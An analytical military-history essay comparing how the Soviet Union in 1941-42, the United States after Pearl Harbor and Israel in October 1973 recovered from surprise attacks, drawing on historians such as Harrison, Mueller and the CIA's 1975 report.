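To produce the weapons, the Soviet Union cut back almost everything else. Military spending rose from 17% of national output in 1940 to about 60% in 1942. Total consumption fell by half, and new investment did not even replace worn-out equipment. On an average day in 1942, about 9,000 members of the armed forces died, along with at least 2,000 civilians who would have survived in peacetime. Harrison believes the country could not have continued like this for more than a few months.

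Russia had collapsed under less pressure in the First World War. Peasants controlled the food supply then, and when factories switched to weapons and stopped making the goods peasants wanted, the peasants sold less food and the cities went hungry. Stalin's government had since forced the peasants onto collective farms, partly so that it could take the harvest. In 1941 it therefore fed the army and the war industries first and left the peasants what remained. The only city to suffer famine was Leningrad, which the Germans had besieged. But collectivization had contributed to a famine that killed millions in the early 1930s, and it left many peasants so bitter that some welcomed the invaders.

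Food alone does not explain why people went on working and fighting when defeat seemed likely. Harrison addresses this with a simple model in which each citizen chooses between serving the country and serving themselves. He calls those who serve the country mice and those who serve themselves rats, though he means no moral judgement. Mice follow orders and share in the benefits of a successful defence. Rats steal food and supplies to get through the war, or seize land and equipment in the hope that a victorious enemy will let them keep them.

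The reward for each choice depends on what everyone else does. When there are few rats, there is plenty to steal, so every war economy has some cheating. As more people cheat, they find less to take and run a greater risk of punishment, until cheating is no more rewarding than honest service and levels off. But rats also take resources away from the war effort, which makes defeat more likely. Beyond a certain proportion of rats, which Harrison calls the point of collapse, people gain more by seizing whatever is left than by serving. Each person who gives up then makes the next more likely to do the same.

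Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating normally settles at 5% of the population and the war effort collapses if it passes 40%. A panic that raises cheating to 20% will die down, because people are still better off serving honestly at that level. If an invasion has made the country so much poorer that the threshold drops to 15%, the same panic will end the war effort.

Something like this nearly happened in October 1941. As the Germans approached Moscow, a false rumour spread that Stalin had left, and crowds rioted and looted. Officials had been ordered to leave the city, and Aleksei Kosygin, a deputy prime minister, found the central government offices empty and the telephones ringing. A well-known caller asked whether the government was going to surrender Moscow. Elsewhere, peasants secretly agreed how to divide up the collective farms when the Germans came.

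The state survived partly because it made giving up more dangerous than continuing. The authorities suppressed news of defeats and shot people for repeating it. Under an order of August 1941, soldiers who let themselves be captured counted as traitors, and their families were penalized. The Germans unintentionally helped by offering Russians almost nothing. They starved prisoners and murdered civilians, and they kept most of the collective farms because they wanted the grain. Barber and Harrison also credit patriotism, since for each citizen who hoped for a German victory, several others wanted the resistance to succeed.

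The Soviet Union also needed someone to give orders. Barber and Harrison write that the invasion was a severe psychological blow to Stalin, who briefly stopped leading. His subordinates helped him regain control by forming a war cabinet around him. Economic planners kept allocating supplies that the Germans had already captured, while local officials and officers improvised.

Harrison's model explains how a country can seem stable and still be close to disaster. He has no doubt that the Soviet Union was near collapse in 1942, but he admits that nobody can measure how close it came.

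### Lend-Lease and the limits of depth

The United States extended Lend-Lease, its programme of wartime aid to allies, to the Soviet Union in August 1941, according to Barber and Harrison. Glantz records a credit of $1 billion that November, but goods took longer to arrive in quantity. Allied aid, mostly American, added about 5% to the resources available to the Soviet Union in 1942, and about 10% in both 1943 and 1944.

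The Red Army fought mainly with Soviet-made weapons, but it came to depend on other countries for transport, communications equipment, fuel and food. Imported radios, field telephones and a million miles of telephone cable helped correct one of its worst weaknesses in 1941, poor communication between commanders and their troops.

The timing suggests that aid did little to stop the Germans before Moscow but much more to keep the country going afterwards. Harrison considers the larger deliveries of 1943 necessary for that year's Soviet offensives, along with the first signs of recovery at home. According to his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin said several times that the Soviet Union would have lost the war without the aid.

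Even so, the Allies did not rescue the Soviet Union. Until the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Red Army faced about 90% of the German army's fighting strength, and Allied aid never supplied more than a small part of what the Soviet Union used. Harrison adds that aid would have been useless if the country had lacked the means or the time to use it.

Depth alone would probably not have been enough either. Retreat gained time and weakened the Germans by lengthening their supply lines, but it also gave up people, mines, farms and factories that the Soviet Union needed to rebuild. In 1942, when the Germans got as far as 1,730 kilometres into the country, the Soviet Union still had plenty of territory behind the front but was much closer to running out of food, fuel and steel. Space helped because the Soviet state was calling up reservists and moving factories while the Germans were still advancing.

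### The cost and the short-war plan

Barber and Harrison estimate that the war killed about 25 million Soviet people, give or take a million. They count deaths above the normal peacetime rate, which should include unreported deaths. At least 8.7 million of the dead were soldiers, and another 13.7 million were civilians under German occupation, including more than 2 million Jews. German records show that 3.3 million of the 5.8 million Soviet soldiers taken prisoner had died by May 1944. Glantz gives much higher figures of 14.7 million military dead and as many as 35 million dead in all. On either estimate, the Soviet Union recovered while taking losses that few states could survive.

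German planners expected to win in 11 to 14 weeks, including a three-week pause to resupply. Megargee traces their confidence to racism, the easy victory over France and the Red Army's poor performance in Poland and Finland. They believed the Soviet state would fall apart after one great defeat, and that it had no strategic reserves to replace the armies they planned to destroy near the border. Germany had barely enough supplies, equipment and replacement troops for the short campaign they planned.

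The early victories seemed to prove them right. On July 3, Halder wrote that Germany had probably won the campaign within fourteen days, and his deputy began preparing for the operations that would follow. An officer in Hitler's headquarters warned on August 6 that the army would not reach its final objectives that year, but Halder and the field commanders still expected to defeat the Soviet Union before winter. The fourteen weeks ended on September 28, two days before the offensive against Moscow began. In December, much of the army's winter clothing was still in depots in Poland.

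## How American industry outlasted Pearl Harbor

Six Japanese aircraft carriers launched about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. Within roughly two hours, many of the Pacific Fleet's battleships were sunk or on fire. But Japan never seriously threatened American factories and shipyards, most of which were on the mainland, more than 3,000 kilometres beyond Hawaii. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had to move its factories out of the path of the German invasion that year.

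### What the attack destroyed and what it missed

In *Quiet Cataclysm* (1995), the political scientist John Mueller counts 101 ships in Pearl Harbor at the time of the attack, of which the Japanese hit about a fifth. Totals of ships sunk or damaged range from 18 to 21, because some historians leave out a tugboat, a floating dry dock and a destroyer lightly damaged by a near miss. All eight battleships in port took hits. The attack killed 2,403 people, destroyed 188 aircraft and damaged another 151.

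Only three of the ships never returned to service. The battleship Arizona exploded, killing 1,177 men. The battleship Oklahoma capsized, and the navy eventually raised it and sold it for scrap. The third was the Utah, an old battleship that the navy was using for target practice.

The battleships Pennsylvania, Maryland and Tennessee were ready for action again by December 20. The Nevada returned at the end of 1942 and the California after about two years. The West Virginia was ready in July 1944 according to Mueller, while Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fit to Fight* (2014) dates its return to the fleet to September. Two destroyers were so badly damaged that workers moved their machinery into new hulls in California. Most of the other damaged ships were back by the middle of 1942.

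The shallow harbour made these repairs possible. Even the dredged channels were only about 12 metres deep, so sunken ships settled where divers could reach them. The salvage teams made about 5,000 dives, totalling about 20,000 hours underwater, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Post-Attack Ship Salvage*. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who took command of the Pacific Fleet later that month, thought it lucky that the fleet had not been at sea. If the ships had sunk in deep water, their crews would have been lost too, and the navy needed those trained men for the new ships it was building.

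The army recovered its air strength in Hawaii even faster. Mechanics could save 80% of its damaged aircraft, and 29 new bombers arrived from the mainland. In less than two weeks the army had almost as many working aircraft there as before the attack.

None of the Pacific Fleet's three carriers was in port when the Japanese attacked. Two were at sea and the third was in San Diego. The attack did not damage the four submarines in the harbour, the submarine base, the repair yards or the fuel tanks. War on the Rocks' *The Shell Game* puts the fuel at 4.5 million barrels, stored above ground in tightly grouped tanks. Samuel Cox, the US Navy's history director, writes in *Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941* (2021) that the Japanese apparently had no plan to attack any of these facilities. Most of their leaders expected the war to end before the facilities could affect it, and smoke from burning oil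 would have hidden the ships from their bombers.

### Was it only an inconvenience?

Mueller argues that the damage was militarily "more of an inconvenience than a disaster". He had made the case more briefly in a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary, *The Real Infamy Was an Unnecessary War* (1991).

He notes that even the newest of the eight battleships was twenty years old, and that the navy planned to declare four of them over-age in 1942, including the two it lost. Carriers were also replacing battleships as the most important warships. Three destroyers were badly damaged, but American industry added 352 new ones to the fleet during the war. At the 1942 rate of production, factories could replace all the aircraft lost at Pearl Harbor in less than three days.

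Japan's other attacks did more lasting harm. By early May 1942, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan had almost finished conquering the resource-rich territories to its south. It had taken Guam, Wake Island, Hong Kong, Malaya, Singapore, the Dutch East Indies and most of the Philippines. Land-based Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship Prince of Wales and the battlecruiser Repulse off Malaya on December 10, 1941. About 80,000 British, Indian and Australian troops surrendered at Singapore in February, and about 75,000 American and Filipino troops surrendered on the Bataan peninsula in April. The Allies had not yet found good tactics against Japan's Zero fighter.

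The Naval Institute connects these defeats to Pearl Harbor, since the crippled fleet could not challenge the Japanese advance, but Mueller argues that an undamaged fleet could not have stopped it either. The American plan to relieve the Philippines would have taken six to nine months, and the reinforcements the garrison needed to hold out for even six were still two months from completion when the war began. In January 1942, army planners estimated that a relief expedition would need at least 1,500 aircraft, seven to nine battleships and five to seven carriers. The United States had seven carriers, four of them in the Atlantic, and Japan had ten. Germany had also declared war by then, which made the Atlantic the more important theatre.

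An attempt at relief might have made matters worse, because Japanese war plans called for luring the American fleet into the western Pacific and destroying it there, where the water was too deep to salvage sunken ships.

Mueller argues persuasively that the damage in Hawaii did not cause the defeats further west. But the same evidence shows how unready the United States was across the whole Pacific, and "inconvenience" poorly describes the first five months of the war. Shipyards could replace a destroyer but not the men captured on Bataan, and American troops did not land in the Philippines again until October 1944.

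Mueller concedes that temporary damage might be enough in a short war, the kind Japan wanted. A battleship that returned to service in 1944 would not have helped if the government had made peace in 1942. His argument therefore depends on the United States having the time and the will to rebuild.

### An industrial base beyond Japan's reach

The United States had time because of the Pacific. The Japanese carriers had to refuel at sea to reach Hawaii, and their planners expected the weather to allow this on only about seven days in December. A sustained attack on the American mainland would have meant operating thousands of kilometres further from home. Japan could not bomb the shipyards of Virginia or the aircraft plants of California, and it had no army to spare for an invasion.

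American rearmament had also begun well before the attack. In July 1940, a few weeks after France surrendered, Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorized an increase of about 70% in the size of the navy so that the United States could fight in the Atlantic and the Pacific at once. Congress appropriated more money for the navy in 1940 than Japan had spent on naval construction in the previous ten years.

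By September 1940 the navy had ordered eleven large carriers of the new Essex class. Shipyards had started work on five of them by the time of Pearl Harbor, and the first entered service on the last day of 1942. Factories were expanding too. In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt had called for 50,000 aircraft a year, and merchant shipbuilding doubled between 1940 and 1941.

This head start saved a lot of time. A wartime battleship took about 32 months to build and a carrier about half as long, so a battleship begun the day after Pearl Harbor would have been ready in August 1944, and a carrier in April 1943. Four new battleships had joined the fleet by August 1942 because the navy had begun them before the war.

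The table compares what the two countries built. It counts fleet carriers, the large and fast type, in the year they entered service.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet carriers, United States | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Fleet carriers, Japan | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Military aircraft, United States | 19,400 | 47,800 | 86,000 | 96,300 |
| Military aircraft, Japan | 5,100 | 8,900 | 16,700 | 28,200 |
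| Merchant ships, United States (thousand tons) | 1,032 | 5,480 | 11,448 | 9,288 |
| Merchant ships, Japan (thousand tons) | 210 | 260 | 769 | 1,699 |

The American lead was larger than the carrier figures show. The United States also added nine light carriers in 1943 and 77 small escort carriers during the war, while three of the Japanese fleet carriers were converted from other ships. An ocean war also depends on merchant shipping, and the United States built about nine times as much of it as Japan over the four years.

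Japan's aircraft output rose more than fivefold in three years, but it started too far behind to catch up. American factories built more military aircraft in 1941, when the United States was at peace until December, than Japanese factories built in 1943.

Mobilization was also much easier for Americans than for Soviet citizens. Consumer spending in the United States rose by 12% between 1939 and 1944, despite rationing. American industrial production grew by 15% a year while eight million men were away from their civilian jobs. By the end of 1943, some munitions plants had closed because they had already made enough. The United States did this while supplying its allies, including the Soviet Union. In 1943, it devoted only about 15% of its resources to the Pacific.

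American industry did not always meet its production targets. In January 1942 Roosevelt asked for 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 the next, and industry delivered about four-fifths of the 1942 target and two-thirds of the 1943 target. There were not yet enough airfields, hangars and repair shops to handle more.

Japanese industry had no such protection. Japan imported much of its oil and ore by sea, and before the war foreign ships had carried 40% of its imports. American submarines attacked this traffic from the start of the war and became much more effective later. Financial History (2020) reports that tankers brought Japan about 1.75 million barrels of oil a month in August 1943 and only 300,000 a month by October 1944. *Military production of Japan* (WW2 Weapons) shows that imports of strategic raw materials in 1944 were less than half their 1941 level. *Japan's economic warfare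 in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024) finds that Japan adapted for a time by building merchant ships faster and substituting domestic materials. This helps explain the jump in Japanese shipbuilding in the table, though much of that output only replaced ships the Americans had sunk.

Japan was a serious opponent despite American superiority. According to a VoxEU commentary, its economy was at least equal to the Soviet Union's from 1942 until the second half of 1944, but it used its steel for ships while the Soviet Union built tanks. An attacker of that size might have beaten the United States if it could have reached American factories as the Germans reached Soviet ones.

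### Japan's plan for a limited war

Japanese leaders knew about the economic gap but went to war anyway because they were running out of oil. In July 1941, after Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets. Britain and the Dutch East Indies did the same, and Japan lost access to about 90% of the oil it needed. Donovan's *Oil Logistics in the Pacific War* puts Japan's reserves that September at 50 million barrels. The navy alone was burning 2,900 barrels an hour, enough to empty the reserves in two years.

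The American terms for lifting the embargo included Japanese withdrawal from China and Indochina. Jeffrey Record, an American defence analyst, describes Japan's alternatives to war as economic suffocation or giving up its empire on the Asian mainland. He thinks this makes Japan's decision to go to war easier to understand, though he also blames Japanese aggression for the conflict.

Japan planned first to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, along with Malaya and the American bases in the Philippines that threatened the sea route home. It would then use Guam, Wake Island and the islands it already held in the central Pacific as a defensive barrier. It hoped the United States would decide that breaking through was not worth the losses, and would negotiate a peace that left Japan with most of what it had taken.

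The third stage was the least developed. The historian John Dower, whom Mueller cites, found that Japanese leaders gave almost no serious thought to how the war would end. They hoped the Allies would get tired of fighting.

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, opposed war with the United States because he did not think Japan could win it. If there had to be a war, he wanted to begin by disabling the Pacific Fleet, because Japan needed most of its navy for the southern conquests and he feared an American attack on its flank. For about thirty years Japanese naval doctrine had been to let the American fleet cross the Pacific, weaken it along the way with submarines and aircraft, and defeat it in one great battle near Japan. Yamamoto thought this too passive. In a letter to a friend, he called his alternative a plan "conceived in desperation".

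The naval staff tested Yamamoto's plan in war games in September 1941 and found it practical but too risky, because it exposed nearly all of Japan's carriers. Yamamoto threatened to resign if they rejected it, and they accepted it about a month later.

According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Yamamoto wanted to keep the Pacific Fleet from interfering for at least six months. The raid achieved that aim, but Japan's plan depended on a short war. After such a delay, the Americans would have no reason to fight a decisive battle until their new ships arrived. The raid's success therefore encouraged them to adopt the long-war strategy that Japan was least able to survive.

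### How the attack affected American will

Before the attack, the American government had no clear idea what Japanese action would bring it into the war. Roosevelt was using economic pressure and some aid to China, and many Americans wanted to stay out of the fighting. An invasion of Malaya or the Dutch East Indies might have left the country divided over going to war. On December 8, the day after the attack, Congress declared war on Japan with only one vote against.

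The way Japan attacked did much to unite Americans. It struck without declaring war, while its diplomats were still in Washington, apparently seeking a settlement. PEN America's *Cultures of War* describes moral outrage and a thirst for revenge, and notes that "Remember Pearl Harbor" became by far the most popular slogan of the war against Japan. Ten years after the war, a Japanese admiral who had taken part in the raid said he deserved medals from the Americans, because nothing but the attack would have united them.

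The National Interest's *Why Japan Failed at Pearl Harbor* suggests that an attack confined to the Philippines would probably not have angered Americans as much as Pearl Harbor did, since few of them could find the islands on a map. The public did react more strongly to Pearl Harbor than to the attack on the Philippines, even though the losses there were greater. This supports the suggestion but doesn't prove it, because Americans heard about both attacks at almost the same time.

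The surprise attack on Pearl Harbor gave Japan an early military advantage but made an early peace much harder to obtain. Still, Japan's hope that the Americans would give up was not absurd. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Mueller also cites, points out that nobody who lived through the Vietnam War can dismiss the possibility that the United States would decide a war in Asia wasn't worth fighting. Six months after Pearl Harbor, only 53% of Americans said they had a clear idea of what the war was about.

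Success also made the Japanese overconfident, which they later called "victory disease". They pushed on towards the Solomon Islands, the Aleutians and Midway instead of strengthening their barrier. At Midway in June 1942 they lost four of the six carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor. Japan's offensive had passed its culminating point six months into the war, before most of the new American ships were ready.

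Mueller thinks American anger did harm. He argues that the United States could have contained Japan, as it later contained the Soviet Union, and perhaps forced it to give up its empire with far fewer deaths. Japan was already bogged down in China and short of oil and shipping. But American economic pressure had just led Japan to attack rather than withdraw, which weakens his argument. Still, a defender that recovers its strength may have a choice about how to use it.

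### Would other targets have changed the result?

According to The National Interest's *Japan's Big World War II Mistake*, Nimitz believed that destroying Pearl Harbor's fuel stores and repair yards would have delayed the American counteroffensive by a year and lengthened the war by two years. His estimate was an experienced commander's judgement rather than a calculation.

Japanese airmen probably never begged Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, the commander of the carriers, to send a third wave against the fuel stores, though popular accounts often say they did. Polmar (2017), in *Commentary*, published a letter from Minoru Genda, who helped plan the raid and was aboard the flagship. Genda recalled no heated discussion and wrote that Nagumo and his chief of staff had ruled out a further attack long before the operation began. Nagumo was worried about the missing American carriers and the aircraft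 still in Hawaii.

A third wave would also have been weaker than the first two. Another article on Weapons and Warfare starts from an estimate that the Japanese had 265 aircraft fit to fly after the raid. They would have needed about 35 to search for the American carriers, and would have kept many more ready to attack them. The article calculates that the rest could have delivered at most 280 bombs of 250 kilograms each, divided among the fuel tanks, the shipyard and other targets. That might have been enough to start a disastrous fire, but it's far from certain that the bombers would have destroyed everything.

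If the Japanese had also destroyed the base at Pearl Harbor and its fuel, the fleet might have had to return to the West Coast, adding thousands of kilometres to every operation. The United States had no other major naval base in the Pacific, and its navy was short of tankers. From the West Coast, the fleet would have had difficulty fighting at Midway in June 1942 or landing troops on Guadalcanal in August. Losing the submarine base would also have slowed the attacks on Japanese shipping, although American submarines could still have operated from Australia.

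Losing the oil stored at Pearl Harbor would have mattered less as American production grew. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the United States delivered more than 25 million barrels of oil to the western Pacific in July 1945 alone, over five times the Pearl Harbor stock. It could deliver far less in 1942, so the worst effects would have come in the first year.

Destroying the carriers might have delayed the Americans longer. If the two carriers based in Hawaii had been in port, they would have been the main targets, and they were more fragile than battleships. Without them, the United States could hardly have won at Midway. Japan would then have entered 1943 with a larger carrier force and a better chance of holding its outer islands.

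Suppose Japan had sunk every major ship in the American navy on December 7, then completed its own building programme without losing a ship. The naval historian H. P. Willmott, whom Mueller quotes, calculated that Japan's fleet would still have been smaller by mid-1944 than the one the Americans could have built in the meantime. Two extra years would not have closed the gap either. One Japanese programme called for 14 new carriers, but John Whitman notes that only two were due in 1944 and five in 1945. The plan relied on steel, fuel and trained crews that Japan did not have.

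Willmott compares numbers of ships and assumes American determination. A longer war would have killed more people on both sides and in occupied Asia, and might have given Americans time to consider a compromise. But Japan would still have been short of oil, and from the summer of 1945 the United States would have had atomic bombs, though it would have needed bases close enough to use them. Destroying the fuel or the carriers would probably have postponed Japan's defeat by a year or two. To avoid defeat, Japan would also have needed the American public to lose interest in a war that had begun with Pearl Harbor.

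## How Israel recovered in October 1973

The United States and the Soviet Union recovered by creating forces they did not have when the war began. Israel had no time for that in 1973, because its war with Egypt and Syria lasted only eighteen days, from October 6 to October 24. Badsey writes in *Military Strategies and the Unexpected Expansion of Conflicts* that when a large, long war expands unexpectedly, recovery depends most on the ability to recruit, train and equip new units. He adds that preparing to do so has often decided wars, except very short ones. Israel had to fight with people it had already trained and mostly with weapons it already owned, so its recovery depended on how quickly they could reach the front.

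### The forces on both fronts

Egypt and Syria attacked shortly before 2 p.m. on October 6. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai Peninsula, and Syrian tanks drove onto the Golan Heights. Israel had captured both territories in 1967. The hour was a compromise, according to *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), a declassified CIA report. The Syrians wanted to start in the morning so they would have a long day of fighting before Israeli reserves could arrive in strength. The Egyptians preferred late afternoon, so they could bring heavy equipment across the canal in the dark.

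The table combines the CIA's figures for the Golan with those for the canal front in HistoryCentral's *1973 Yom Kippur War*.

| | Syria, Golan | Israel, Golan | Egypt, Suez Canal | Israel, Sinai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 70,000 | 7,500 | 100,000 | 450 on the canal line |
| Tanks | 950 | 181 | 1,350 | 290 |
| Artillery pieces | 600 to 700 | 50 | 2,000 | 44 |

The attackers had about five times as many tanks as the Israelis on each front, though the exact numbers are uncertain. HistoryNet puts the number of Syrian tanks at 1,400, and an early analysis, *The Lessons of the 1973 Arab–Israeli War*, warned that published equipment figures seemed too low.

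### The early losses

Israel defended the canal with a string of small forts called the Bar Lev Line and kept its tanks further back. When the Egyptians crossed and surrounded the forts, Israeli tanks drove forward without infantry to rescue the garrisons. This had worked in 1967, but the Egyptian infantry now had anti-tank missiles and stood their ground. About half of the Israeli tanks in the Sinai were out of action within 36 hours.

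On the southern Golan, the 188th Armoured Brigade had 76 working tanks when the war began and 13 a day later. By then the Syrians held nearly half of the Heights.

Jennings, in *Crossing under Fire*, puts Israel's losses in the opening days at 40% of its armour and 30 attack aircraft. Israel had about 1,950 tanks, so the 40% probably refers only to those already at the front. By the CIA's count, Israel lost 102 of its roughly 350 aircraft over the whole war, half of them on each front. It had lost more aircraft per flight in 1967, but in 1973 Arab air defences kept its pilots from giving the army much close support.

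Two reserve divisions, under Generals Avraham Adan and Ariel Sharon, reached the canal on October 7 and 8. They came without their artillery, because there were too few transporters and some of the guns needed maintenance. Israel counterattacked on October 8 anyway. One tank battalion charged into an Egyptian ambush and lost nearly all its tanks, and the Egyptians captured its commander. By the next day Israel had sent about 700 tanks to the Sinai, but only 300 were working.

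Israel had no second set of reserves to call up, so unlike Stalin it could not replace armies wasted in premature counterattacks. After October 8 the Israelis stopped charging the Egyptian positions and waited for the Egyptians to attack.

### What the Sinai gave Israel and the Golan did not

Israel captured both the Sinai and the Golan in 1967, and the Sinai is more than fifty times as large, based on figures in Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a study for the US Army. When the Syrians had advanced about 25 kilometres across the Golan, some of their tanks overlooked a bridge over the Jordan. An Egyptian advance of the same distance would still have left most of the Sinai between the Egyptian army and Israel.

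Because of this difference, the Israelis decided to hold the Egyptians in the Sinai, defeat the Syrians first and then turn south. The CIA thought Israel had little choice, since the Syrians were much closer to its towns. Israel also accepted much greater risks in the air over the Golan, where it lost three times as many aircraft per flight as it did over the Egyptian front.

Holding the Sinai gave Israel more room to recover from a surprise attack, but it also made one easier to achieve. The CIA argued that by occupying the canal's east bank, Israel had lost its advance warning of an Egyptian attack. The armies faced each other across the canal, so Egyptian troops could prepare to attack from places where they routinely held exercises.

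### The brigade sent north

Because the Golan had so little depth, Israel needed more forces ready there. In late September it ordered the 7th Armoured Brigade north from its base at Beersheba, in the Negev Desert. The soldiers flew north and took over tanks the army stored there, which was quicker than moving their own. The first battalion reached the Golan on October 3 and the last arrived two hours before the attack.

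According to Gat's INSS essay, sending the brigade raised the number of tanks on the Golan from 77 to 177, slightly fewer than the CIA counted. Israeli military intelligence still thought there would be no war. The army sent the brigade anyway because of what the Syrian forces could do, whatever their government intended. Israel had also moved a reserve armoured brigade to a camp closer to the front during an alert earlier that year. Gat believes these two decisions saved the Golan.

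The 7th Brigade's part in the battle supports him. It took over the northern half of the front, where a gap between two hills led down a gentle slope towards the Jordan. A Syrian division attacked there and made almost no progress. The 188th Brigade had 76 tanks and lost most of them defending the southern half. Without the 7th, it would have had to defend the whole Golan with those tanks.

### The last night's warning

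Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of President Sadat of Egypt, warned Israel the night before the attack that war was coming. In The Jerusalem Post's reconstruction, the message reached Tel Aviv at about 4:30 a.m. At a meeting that began at 8 a.m., the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, opposed mobilization because war was not certain, while the chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to mobilize immediately. Prime Minister Golda Meir sided with Elazar at about 9 a.m. but rejected his proposal for a pre-emptive air strike.

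Marwan had said the war would start at 6 p.m., four hours later than it did. Even so, Israel had five hours to begin mobilizing. When the Syrians attacked, reserve crews were already changing into uniform and loading their tanks in camps at the foot of the Golan.

The first reserve tanks went into battle there at about 10:30 p.m., roughly thirteen and a half hours after Meir's decision. The Syrians destroyed almost all of this single company within minutes, but their column on that road stopped. If Israel had started mobilizing only when the attack began, and the reserves had taken just as long, those tanks would have arrived at about 3:30 a.m. The Syrians, who had begun to break through the line at nightfall, would have had most of the night to advance down the road.

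According to the newspaper's article, Marwan very probably saved the Golan, while Gat credits the earlier reinforcement. Both may be right, because the Israelis came so close to losing the Heights. On the morning of October 7, the general commanding the northern front told Dayan he was not sure he could hold. Dayan warned the air force commander that "the Third Temple is in danger", meaning the state of Israel. Dayan had the Jordan bridges mined, and the army prepared to evacuate the Golan.

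### How the reserves reached the front

Israel's population was too small, and its economy too industrialized, to support a large standing army. It kept a core of professional soldiers, along with conscripts doing their national service. Everyone else with military training returned to civilian life as a reservist and could be called up for up to a month each year. In a war, the regular army was to hold the line until the reservists arrived.

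Israel's reserve system depended on calling people up quickly and having equipment ready for them. Neither went smoothly in October 1973. The army had neglected its records, so the alert did not reach everyone. One unit could not find its anti-tank missiles, and binoculars had disappeared from some tank units, allegedly because infantrymen had taken them as status symbols.

The reserves still arrived faster than Israel's own plans had called for. The CIA estimated that the first units were in action on both fronts within 12 hours. Most of two armoured divisions reached the canal, which was much further away than the Golan, in 24 to 36 hours. Three armoured divisions reached the Golan in less than 72 hours, and most of their strength was there within 48. Syria had assumed that no reserves could reach the Golan in less than 24 hours and expected to capture it before then, according to Mosaic's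 *The Lone Tank Brigade That Saved the Golan Heights* (2019).

In the north, the army got this speed by giving up organization. It sent tanks forward as soon as each had a full crew, and officers formed them into units by radio along the way. Soldiers went into battle with people they had never met, under commanders they had never heard of. Almost no crews stopped to align their gunsights. The lieutenant leading one group of three tanks had not commanded a tank for years, and he was trying to remember how the radio worked as he drove up to the Heights.

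This could easily have ended in disaster. The CIA says it did not because the reservists were well trained and the army had standardized the layout of its equipment, so anyone who had trained on one Centurion tank could work in any other.

### Why the Syrian attack stopped

The Syrian attack had begun to slow before most of the reserves arrived. Syrian engineers planned to cross the Israeli anti-tank ditch at about thirty places but at first managed only about eleven. In the south, two Syrian divisions broke through on a front six kilometres wide and then spread out. The surviving tanks of Israel's 188th Brigade were scattered too, and the CIA thought this might have saved them, because the Syrians could not destroy them all at once. In one action, by Israeli count, eight Israeli tanks attacked a Syrian brigade from the side and knocked out sixty of its tanks.

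The Syrians had also bypassed the Israeli hilltop outposts, which kept firing on the roads below. Rough volcanic ground confined most vehicles to those roads, where supplies and infantry got stuck in traffic jams or came under fire from the outposts and Israeli aircraft. The aircraft flew 284 strike missions over the Golan on October 7. The Syrian tanks reached their furthest point around noon that day, 22 hours into the war. In the south, they had passed their culminating point after about 25 kilometres, with no fresh troops behind them.

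In the north, the battle for the gap between the hills lasted almost three days. By the morning of October 9, the 7th Brigade was down to 40 working tanks and had almost run out of ammunition. Syria had just sent in its last large reserve. Then 13 Israeli tanks, some from what remained of the 188th, appeared on the Syrian flank and opened fire, and the Syrians pulled back.

Israel claimed that Syria lost 650 tanks in this sector. Observers later counted at least 166 wrecks there, but by then the Israelis had begun clearing them away, so the claim is hard to check.

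By October 10 Israel had regained almost all of the pre-war line. It invaded Syria the next day, and by October 14 it had stopped on high ground about 30 kilometres from Damascus. The Syrians had retreated in good order and Iraqi troops were arriving to help them. Israel was unwilling to accept the losses that going further would have brought.

### Egypt's limited aims

Israel could concentrate on Syria in the first week only because the Egyptian army stayed close to the canal. The Egyptians had planned to take a strip 8 to 10 kilometres deep, dig in and let the Israelis wear themselves out attacking it. Gawrych explains that Sadat chose a political aim because he knew the military odds were against him. Syria, in contrast, tried to take back the whole Golan at once.

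An immediate Egyptian advance would have been very dangerous for Israel. By early on October 8, Israel had only about 150 working tanks left from its original Sinai force, and its reserve divisions were still arriving. If the Egyptians had headed for the mountain passes further east, Israel would probably have had to divert troops and aircraft from the Golan, where it had none to spare.

But Egypt might not have been able to advance that quickly. Most of its armoured reserve did not cross the canal until October 12 and 13, and its anti-aircraft missiles protected only about the first 28 kilometres of the Sinai. The CIA concluded that Egyptian planners had learned from the 1967 war that their troops were good at defending prepared positions and bad at coping with rapid change. The planners therefore had the troops rehearse the crossing until they needed hardly any orders from above, but had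 no equally good plan for what came next. Egypt chose limited aims partly because of these limits on what its army could do.

The CIA also found Egypt's intentions ambiguous. Some reports described a final phase of the plan that included a drive through the passes, but Egypt seemed willing to settle for less. Its limited aims certainly helped Israel recover more quickly and with fewer losses. It is harder to judge whether Israel would have recovered without them. The desert would have given Israel some time, and an Egyptian army deep in the Sinai would have been exposed to the Israeli air force.

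### From the Egyptian advance to the ceasefire

Egypt did attack towards the passes on October 14, when it was too late. The plan required its tanks to advance beyond their missile cover, against Israeli crews who were better at long-range gunnery and were waiting for them. The attack lasted one day, and Egypt reportedly lost 200 tanks. It was so half-hearted that some analysts thought its real purpose was to draw Israeli forces away from Syria. By then Israel had finished its main offensive there and was moving troops south.

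On the night of October 15, Sharon's division crossed the canal into Egypt. Years earlier, as commander of the Israeli forces in the Sinai, Sharon had a section of the sand wall along the canal weakened and marked so that troops could knock it down quickly. The operation still went badly at first. Two divisions jammed the narrow tracks to the crossing site, and some of the bridging equipment was wider than the roads. Only one tank battalion crossed early on October 16, on rafts.

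Egypt had nine divisions on the east bank and only five widely spaced brigades to defend the west. Its commanders were also slow to understand the Israeli crossing. On October 18, as a second Israeli division was crossing, Cairo radio was still reporting that seven Israeli tanks had crossed and then withdrawn. Egypt would give up the land it had gone to war for if it brought troops back to stop the Israelis, but it might lose all those troops if it left them on the east bank. By October 24, Israel had 15,000 to 20,000 men and about 500 tanks west of the canal.

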